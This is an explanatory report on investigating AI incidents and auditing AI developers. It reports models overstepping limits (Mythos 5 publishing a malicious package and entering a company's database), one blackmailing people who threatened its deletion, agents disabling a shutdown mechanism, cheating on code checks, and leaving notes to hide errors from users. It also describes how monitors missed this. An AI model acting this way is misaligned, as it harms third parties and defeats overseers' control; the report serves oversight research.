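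Anthropic's description of that incident suggests a cause missing from the other three: the model had no working way to end its task. Anthropic tested this idea on the internal research model by telling it that it could, without penalty, end a task that had become impossible. The model then gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. An investigator who stopped at the open internet connection would have missed this simple fix.

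### One malicious package, five places to stop

The Mythos 5 incident has the most complete published record and shows what an investigator gains by tracing the causes further back. The exercise included a document telling employees of a fictional company to install a Python software package that did not exist. Mythos 5 decided to publish malicious code under that name on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from, and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for a phone number to get one, and then for money to pay for the number. After about 1,400 actions it had published the package, and 15 outside systems ran it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

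| Where the search stops | Evidence needed | Likely remedy | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's act | The full transcript, and a copy of the model to rerun | Software that blocks such actions | Whoever runs the agent |
| The task design | The prompt, network settings and intended solution | A sealed network, stated limits and a solvable task | Irregular and Anthropic |
| The training | Training tasks and transcripts, and earlier versions of the model | Repair of flawed tasks, and training in when to stop | Anthropic |
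| The monitoring | Records of which monitors ran, what they flagged and who looked | Live monitoring by software that can end a run | Irregular and Anthropic |
| The management decision | Release documents, internal messages and interviews with those who decided | A rule on when a bad safety result delays a release | Anthropic's executives and board, or a regulator |

Anthropic tested whether its existing safeguards would have stopped the package, and found that the filter in its programming tool would have blocked 66% of the model's actions. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried something similar after being blocked, and the filter blocked it again. Anthropic thinks the filter would broadly have worked. But blocking the act would leave the model just as ready to try it.

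None of the task prompts named the systems that were in scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testing partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and to confirm that each challenge has a solution. But when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the limits into the Mythos 5 transcript, the model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. A limit in the opening prompt might lose its effect in the same way over 1,400 actions, although Anthropic did not test that directly.

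Sealing the network has limits too, because some tests need the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose. A misconfiguration can't explain that incident, so it probably doesn't fully explain the other one.

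Anthropic found that in about one in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 excused dishonest or destructive actions as harmless because the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes involved faulty computer tasks that the model could not solve in the intended way. The settings were in fact simulated, but Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

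Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. More coverage alone might not have caught this incident. When Anthropic later ran its offline monitor over the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. An investigation that stopped at the lack of coverage would have recommended wider use of an ineffective monitor.

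Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included a few tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits and accept failure. Staff suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, so they left them out of the second version. That version scored slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says it is "reasonably confident" that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse.

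In the spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed ones. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month in April to deal with this. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

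Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, much of which is embarrassing. But it writes "we" throughout, so outsiders don't know who chose the second version, whether anyone objected, or what the safety staff advised. The company promises not to accept this kind of compromise with more powerful models, and an investigator would want to see the rule that holds it to that promise.

Anthropic's own account goes back one step further. In its August post, it wrote about the tension between safety and speed and about races between companies, and called for coordinated pacing across the industry. If competition made a more usable model hard to resist, no single company could remove that cause. An investigator could report it, but governments or the industry as a whole would have to address it.

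### Can anyone trace the behaviour to training?

A company might object that letting outsiders investigate training is pointless, because nobody can yet say which part of training produced a given act. Anthropic's results give this objection some support. The company had every record and staff who knew the systems, but could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning. Mild forms of it appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0% of its late ones, so training did not obviously reward it. For some other models, the rate in training had little connection with their behavior in tests.

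Research on model forensics, the study of why a model did something, also gives reasons for caution. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm. The post collects ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. The researchers traced this to confusion about which instruction took priority, and the behaviour disappeared once they clarified this. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 was threatened with deletion and blackmailed the people responsible in 86% of runs, but in only 18% after the researchers removed one instruction from the prompt.

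Deciding between the two explanations takes experiments, which may not settle the question. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a check to some code, but old errors in the code blocked it. In 13% of runs it got round the block and left the errors in place. It cheated less when the researchers reduced the number of errors, which suggests that it was avoiding the work. They then let it choose between a narrow review that would miss the workaround and a broad one that would catch it. It did not choose the narrow review more often when it had cheated, though the researchers accept that it may have recognised the test or found it confusing.

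Experiments like these are fairly good at showing which features of a situation triggered the behaviour. They need a complete transcript and copies of the files the agent worked on, and they are less reliable when the agent used live websites that nobody can recreate. They don't show which part of training made the model responsive to those features, so the objection is right that an investigator often can't identify the training run responsible.

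Investigators can still examine training, because they can test a remedy without knowing the full cause. Anthropic continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with a wider range of tasks that teach restraint. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, the copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. Similarly, the NTSB never established for certain what ignited the fuel vapour on TWA flight 800, but it could still object to a design that accepted flammable vapour in the tank.

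The results of another Anthropic experiment are also easy to overinterpret. The company deliberately trained an Opus model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and none of the eight normally trained models ever did. So flawed training can produce this kind of behaviour. But Mythos 5 was one of the eight, so the experiment doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved as it did on PyPI.

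Anthropic's search for causes in the training also brought to light the choice between the two versions, which the company would probably not have published otherwise. Investigators can use documents and witnesses to establish who made that choice and why, as they would in any other industry, without a theory about the model's motives.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic ran all the experiments on the four incidents itself and relied heavily on language models to grade the results, so an outside check would be valuable. In September, it announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR initially has eight weeks, which the two can extend by mutual agreement, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's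 employees may share confidential information with it.

These are better terms than METR had at OpenAI, where the investigators got two days, later extended to six, and could not go outside the agreed dates. Under the new terms, METR could ask staff about the choice between the two versions of Mythos 5, unless the agreement contains a limit that Anthropic hasn't described. Anthropic's four-sentence public description doesn't cover whether METR may search the training data, or whether Anthropic can remove material from the report. It also doesn't cover whether METR may run the models, although Anthropic said in July that it was discussing access to them. The four incidents don't include the UK institute's, and Anthropic plans to assess the transcripts from that one itself.

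If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it was from a separate, 11-week investigation of how the company uses AI to speed up its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included nothing on the four incidents, so the public had only Anthropic's account of why they happened.

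## How is the scope of an AI audit defined, and what can the auditor then conclude?

AI companies use the term "independent assessment" for work ranging from a check of one table of results to months inside the company. Financial auditors have long had rules that tie what they may say to what they were able to examine. Two of these rules are useful for AI. Both come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards many countries use.

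### When evidence is missing

International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out what a financial auditor should do when the scope of an audit is limited. If a manufacturer won't let its auditor count the stock in one warehouse, for example, the auditor first asks the managers to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the board and looks for the same evidence elsewhere, such as in delivery records and later sales. If that evidence is good enough, the auditor can still give an ordinary opinion.

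If evidence is missing, the auditor has to judge how much it could matter. A gap is material if it could hide an error large enough to influence the people who rely on the accounts, and pervasive if that error could distort the accounts as a whole. When the gap is material but confined to one item, such as stock that nobody could count, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts "except for the possible effects" of that gap. When the gap is also pervasive, the auditor resigns if that is practical and legal, and otherwise issues a disclaimer, which gives no opinion on the accounts.

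A disclaimer is not an accusation, unlike an adverse opinion, which the standard allows only when the auditor has enough evidence that the accounts are wrong. This distinction would help in AI, where people tend to read "the evaluators could not confirm this" as either a scandal or a formality.

Suppose an AI company claims that a monitor reviews everything its internal agents do, but one of its forty teams has no logs to show the auditor. The auditor would have to consider the worst thing the gap could hide, and the gap's size is a poor guide to that. The missing logs might contain nothing important, or they might contain the only occasion on which an agent copied a model's weights to an outside server. Accountants would probably treat this as a confined gap and give a qualified opinion, but they can usually estimate what an uninspected warehouse is worth compared with the whole business.

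### When the client writes the list of checks

The second rule is International Standard on Related Services 4400, which covers agreed-upon procedures. The client and the accountant agree on a list of specific checks, and the client confirms that the list suits its purpose. The accountant carries out each check and reports the result as a fact that another accountant could verify. The accountant must state in the report that this is not an assurance engagement, that they give no opinion, and that further checks might have revealed other matters.

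An AI company could hire an accountant to confirm that it ran the 50 safety tests in its published table. The accountant might report that 50 test records exist and 49 match the published scores. That report would not show whether the model is safe, whether the 50 tests were the right ones, or whether the company ran another test and left it out because of the result. This work is useful as long as nobody calls it an audit. New York City's bias audit of hiring software is similar, since the auditor calculates a prescribed ratio and the law sets no pass mark.

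A company can mislead people by announcing that outsiders have "independently verified" its safety testing. The accountant's report would have stated the limits of the work, but the announcement probably wouldn't, and most people will see only the announcement.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to provide much more than this. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" systems are those no more than a year behind the best. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

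Not every audit can go equally deep, so four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What the auditor can say |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline | Mainly that a particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is right |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Something about risk across the company, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on its word |
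| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | More about the whole company on fewer assumptions, but without excluding serious deception |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

The "if" in the first row is a major condition. Boeing's commercial division told the NTSB that it had no test data on heat in the fuel tank, and an AAL-1 auditor in the same position would have repeated that in good faith. By Boeing's account nobody lied, so an auditor needs some protection against honest mistakes as well as deception.

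An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is but not what the audit covered, so a company could advertise an AAL-2 audit without mentioning that it covered only information security. Some of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain work if companies adopted it. Still, the current alternative is for each assessor to invent its own way of describing how sure it is.

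### What access lets an evaluator rule out

An auditor's access limits what they can conclude, even when the question is as simple as whether a model can help build a weapon. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for such tests. Each level combines access to the model with information about it, and the paper treats the time allowed for testing as a further aspect of access.

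At access level 1 (AL1), evaluators have black-box access: they send the model questions, read its answers and sometimes its chain of thought, and get very little other information about it. At AL2, they have grey-box access, which lets them see some of the model's internal numbers, and they get substantial information about the model. At AL3, they have white-box access, which lets them examine all of the model's internal workings and retrain it, and they get comprehensive information about it.

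The internal numbers include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 50,000 attempts, a black-box evaluator might ask a thousand times and never see it. An evaluator with log-probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to write a given dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear.

An evaluator who gets a model to produce dangerous instructions has shown that it can, whatever the access level, but a failed attempt shows only that the methods used didn't work in the time available. A company's guardrails may also block the answer, in which case the evaluator learns about the guardrails but little about the model itself. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect deeper access mostly to reduce false negatives, where a test misses a danger that exists. More time also helps. Apollo Research and the UK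 AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest time frame Charnock and colleagues consider is more than 20 business days.

The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues think these correspond to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively. If they are right, AL1, the most limited of the three, satisfies "best practice", although most readers would take that phrase to mean the best access.

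Companies have real reasons to limit access to their models. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and someone who evaluates several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage such risks with reading rooms, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. That is reasonable for documents but less certain for retraining, since an evaluator who can retrain a model can remove its refusals. Even with the deepest access to a model, an evaluator cannot tell from the model alone whether anyone at the company reads the monitor's alerts.

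### One model or the whole company

Evaluating one model before release is useful because the result can change the company's decision. METR still does these evaluations, most recently for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to its *Updates*. But METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before release is inadequate for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer uses it.

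In the Hugging Face attack, for example, nearly all of the agents ran on an unreleased model, so a review tied to release would not have covered it. Similarly, someone testing Mythos 5 before release would have tested the version Anthropic handed over and had no reason to ask about the other version or why the company preferred this one.

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about the whole from a test of one part. They want auditors to assess the company as a whole, examining its digital systems, computing hardware and governance together. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR likewise calls periodic assessment of a company for misalignment "much more promising" than assessing a single model at release.

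However, a company-wide assessment takes a long time and soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically review slow-changing things such as governance in depth, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes from day to day. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to expire when those conditions end.

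### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried the company-wide approach in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after each company had approved which of its non-public information could appear in it.

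METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

METR says it could state this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed because its analysis was broad and its access was deep. Some of the evidence still depended on what the companies told it. For example, one reason METR thought monitoring would work was that the models reason in readable language, and for this it relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible.

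The audit's question also limits its conclusion. An agent that stayed within its assigned job and quietly skewed the results of a safety experiment would not have started a rogue deployment, and neither would one that slipped a weakness into code that an employee then approved. Either could weaken human control over later models. METR's finding about robustness doesn't cover these indirect routes, so summarizing it as "the agents could not escape control" overstates its scope.

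The period an audit covers also limits what the auditor can conclude. METR published its report two months after the period it covered had ended, and a week after agents in OpenAI's training runs had begun leaving notes for each other. METR had warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, so its report dealt with later developments about as well as a report on a past period can.

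None of the four companies could veto the public report, which METR counts as an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could leave the pilot without public disclosure until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. A financial auditor whose client withholds records has to resign or disclose the problem, whereas METR had agreed in advance not to disclose a withdrawal.

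METR also let companies redact or anonymise their non-public information, and mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions, dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. It did this partly to preserve the working relationships it depends on. METR disclosed these choices itself, which few auditors in any industry do. Given them, the report's general conclusion is probably sound, but a company's absence from a criticism is weak evidence in its favour.

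### Reviews of a single section

METR also reviews parts of Anthropic's own risk reports, which is a much narrower job. It judges whether the argument Anthropic has written holds up. The scope of a review is a chapter, and METR's access has varied a lot between reviews.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field was very low.

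METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, which METR found too small and too loosely framed to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. An auditor who could only answer "agree" or "disagree" could not have reported both that Anthropic's evidence didn't support its claim and that the claim later turned out to be right.

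Anthropic then revised its text, and METR published reviews of both versions but told readers to prefer the review of the original. This is a sensible practice, because a company could otherwise use the reviewer's criticism to improve its draft and publish only the new version with a favourable review.

The October review of the misalignment section was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state at the top that they worked solely from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.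 Reviewers who have only the text can judge whether the eight claims, if true, would establish the conclusion, but not whether the experiments behind them were done properly.

METR had far more evidence for the R&D section of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was part of a wider assessment in which Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

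The two reviews cover neighbouring chapters of the same report but rely on very different evidence. Someone who hears that METR "reviewed Anthropic's risk report" will reasonably assume that both chapters received the more thorough review.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR's greater access therefore didn't let the public see more. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible readings, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

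Similarly, people who rely on a company's accounts never see the auditor's working papers. They can trust the auditor's opinion partly because someone inspects the auditors (in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board). Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Without one, nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check how METR weighed the redacted evidence.

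### What a clean sample shows

Auditors can rarely read everything, so they read a sample. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 runs and an auditor reads 1,000 runs chosen at random. The chance that none of them contains misbehavior is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905, so the auditor has only about a 9.5% chance of seeing even one case.

The auditor doesn't know the true rate and has to work out the highest rate that could plausibly have produced a clean sample. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.003, or 0.3%. At any higher rate, a clean sample would occur less than one time in twenty, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit.

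That bound is 30 times the true rate in the example. If the company runs its agents a million times a day, the clean sample is compatible with up to about 3,000 bad runs daily. The auditor would have to read about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 behaviour at least once.

To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, according to company documentation quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The sample mixed several versions of the model, including partly trained ones, so fewer than 1,000 transcripts came from the version people would use. If a third of them did, a clean result would put an upper bound of only about 0.9% on that version's rate of deliberate underperformance. Mythos 5 made excuses for harmful actions in about 1 of 4,000 training episodes. A random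 sample of 1,000 episodes would have had only about a 22% chance of including one of these cases.

The bound also assumes that the reader recognises every case of misbehaviour and that the runs are independent. If a grading model misses half the cases, the bound doubles to 0.6%. Agents cheat far more on impossible tasks than on others, so an auditor who picks ten tasks at random and reads 100 runs of each may have only ten independent observations.

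If the company hand-picks the sample, the auditor can't calculate a limit on the rate of bad runs, however many clean transcripts the sample contains. The calculation requires every run to have a known chance of selection, and when the company chooses, a bad run may have no chance at all. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if the company sends the runs that were easiest to export or those from its best-documented team.

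The bias can also go the other way. OpenAI first chose the Hugging Face transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which helped find attackers but made the transcripts a poor guide to how agents usually behave. METR and Redwood used a small random sample to estimate how much activity the transcripts missed. Of the 15 messages about the attack in that sample, they could match three to an author. With so few messages, the result is consistent with coverage anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but even at the top of that range, more than half of the activity was probably missing.

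For rare events, a targeted search works better than a random sample, as long as the auditor words the conclusion to reflect how the search was done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's wider, two-stage search for incidents. Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again.

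Anthropic can say that there were at least four incidents, but to say that there were only four, it would need to know how often the search misses one. The search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. All four also came from exercises built by the same partner, so an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to spot. An auditor could test this by planting a few hundred fake incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

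### Writing the scope down

California's AB 1405 will require registered auditors to report what they didn't assess. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning in a standard structure. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues opens with a statement of two short paragraphs that changes how one reads the rest.

The reviewer in the deletion case could do the same in a page. They would name the agent, the model version it ran on and the nights the logs cover. They would separate what they confirmed in the raw logs from what the firm's staff told them, and say who chose the records. They would list what they asked for and didn't get, starting with the developer's notes on the model update, and explain what difference those could have made. They would also state what rights the firm had over the text, whether the firm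 used them, who paid for the review, and that the findings stop applying once the developer updates the model again. Finally, they would mention that forty other customers had given the agent the same permission, and that nobody had looked at their backups.

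## How much may outside assessors examine inside AI companies?

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR online access to the model, including its raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), and answered a list of questions. METR (2026) warned at the top of its account that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

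An embedded assessor works inside the company for a period. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to thezvi. Altman called this "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

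Employee-level access is an imprecise standard, because employees of an AI company don't all see the same things. Someone in sales, for example, can't read the training code. METR was more precise in October, when it wrote that outsiders running experiments should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Employees can also draw on sources that no contract lists, such as years of old messages and colleagues who remember why somebody switched off a test.

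Companies have some reason to give outside assessors less access than employees. An employee who reads the training code normally can't publish a report about it, and the company can dismiss one who does. METR has people inside Anthropic while it assesses OpenAI, so each company has to worry that they might share its confidential information with the other. Some gap in access is therefore reasonable, and the argument since September has been about how large OpenAI has made it.

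### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with four outside assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; and two research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and, as thezvi noticed, did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

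The four engagements differ in purpose and terms. METR's focuses on reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | What happens inside models during training |
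| For how long | Four months, with six people | A first phase, with no length announced | Six weeks, then about eight more in early 2027 if both sides go ahead | No end date announced |
| Which staff it may speak to | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI's description of the work names none | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience for the work |
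| What OpenAI may withhold or redact | Whatever it considers infeasible or risky to share, or its intellectual property; confidential material in the reports | Material outside the chosen run and the agreed access; confidential material in the findings | Models and documents it has not selected; confidential material in the findings | Confidential material in the findings |
| What the public will see | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Findings, except those on models that only OpenAI uses | Some findings as the work goes on |

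Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor training and fix faults. Nobody has given them a claim to check or a standard to apply. thezvi thought it looked like contract work, and added that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion but that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but the public will learn only what Goodfire publishes.

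Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests, which is useful because OpenAI relies on them when it claims that a model behaves as intended. But Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a similar problem in another internal model, it would have to keep that result private.

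The planned second round with Transluce would go further and include information on how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release a model. This round is the only part of the programme that clearly touches on management decisions. thezvi objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. For example, OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a test continue after an alert would fall outside all four.

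### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's subject is subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them internally.
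4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Written claims are themselves an advance. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued in September that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature, because the companies don't make structured, standard claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Apollo at least has four sentences to test. One good counterexample would refute any of them, but proving one would take far more evidence than four months of work is likely to produce.

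Apollo should have the most material to examine on the claim about training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it can see the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any reasoning OpenAI kept, and can send questions to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. If training had given high rewards to answers in which the model hid a mistake, Apollo could find those answers. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a good place to start, because OpenAI has reported that during training the model began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

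Tests can only weakly support the second claim, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can behave differently when they do.

The claim about internal use is about the past, so Apollo's assessment of it depends on which records Apollo may open. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took control of parts of the company's infrastructure, and an assessor of internal use would want to know whether that was subversion. If the agreed period starts in August, Apollo could truthfully report that it found no attempt at subversion. It could report the same if OpenAI doesn't count a test run as "internal use".

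The last claim is probably the hardest to support for the newest models. Monitoring a model's reasoning requires being able to read it. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that in early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the remaining three. Each will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

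### What OpenAI can hold back

OpenAI can keep material out of Apollo's reports in two ways. It can withhold the material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a draft, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI has agreed not to do either merely because the material is unfavourable.

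Apollo can check that promise only for redactions. It will have seen the material OpenAI wants to remove, so it can judge whether the stated reason is honest, and its terms let it explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It can't do this for material it has never seen. If OpenAI says that exporting a set of logs is technically infeasible, Apollo may have no way to tell whether that is the real reason or the logs are embarrassing. Because OpenAI can redact the reports, it also has less reason to withhold material from the assessors, although redaction doesn't address its worry about what they might remember.

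Even a fair redaction process takes a lot of an assessor's time. *total research transparency would be nice*, written just after its author ran a months-long assessment of several AI companies, complains that evaluators have to justify in advance everything they want to publish. Companies could instead be required to show what harm each disclosure would do. Apollo's terms move slightly in that direction, since OpenAI must request a redaction and can't give embarrassment as the reason.

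### What happens when an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo has agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Accident investigators and financial auditors would find this rule unfamiliar. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for a weekend in October. If OpenAI has shared the monitoring records, Apollo can check them for a gap and, if it finds one, publish the finding on its own authority. If OpenAI hasn't shared them, Apollo can ask it to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, the public may learn little more than that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant to detection, because the details came from the engineer.

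The rule has a sensible purpose. Employees misremember, pass on rumours and speak outside their field, and a formal statement commits the company, unlike an informal conversation. OpenAI could also be embarrassed later if it attested to something false.

But the rule gives the company a say over testimony about itself. In August, an OpenAI researcher told METR and Redwood that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and METR and Redwood published the statement. To publish it under Apollo's terms, they would have needed either OpenAI's attestation or training data that the agreement kept from them. OpenAI might well have agreed, since it said something similar in its own report. European aviation law also restricts the use of witness statements, but to protect the witness and future investigations, and the airline doesn't decide which statements the investigator may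 rely on.

The attestation rule also works badly for employees. Apollo has to record its formal conversations, and if someone who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee with a safety concern will therefore have to tell the company in order to tell the assessors, and may find it easier not to report the concern at all.

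### METR's proposal and its smaller job

In October, METR published *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which proposes how developers could work with METR and what the public needs to know. On alignment, METR wants to analyse a developer's internal incidents and find out whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. On control, it would assess whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm and get away with it. It would also measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research, as METR did at Anthropic that autumn.

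Suppose a company tests a model, catches it lying, and trains it until it passes. The model may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to suppress its lying only in situations that resemble the test. Its score would be the same either way. To find out which happened, an outside assessor would have to know what the company trained on after each bad result, and then test the model in situations the company hadn't used. Cotra described the same difficulty when she wrote that it was hard to tell whether a company's training had simply taught its models to game the published tests.

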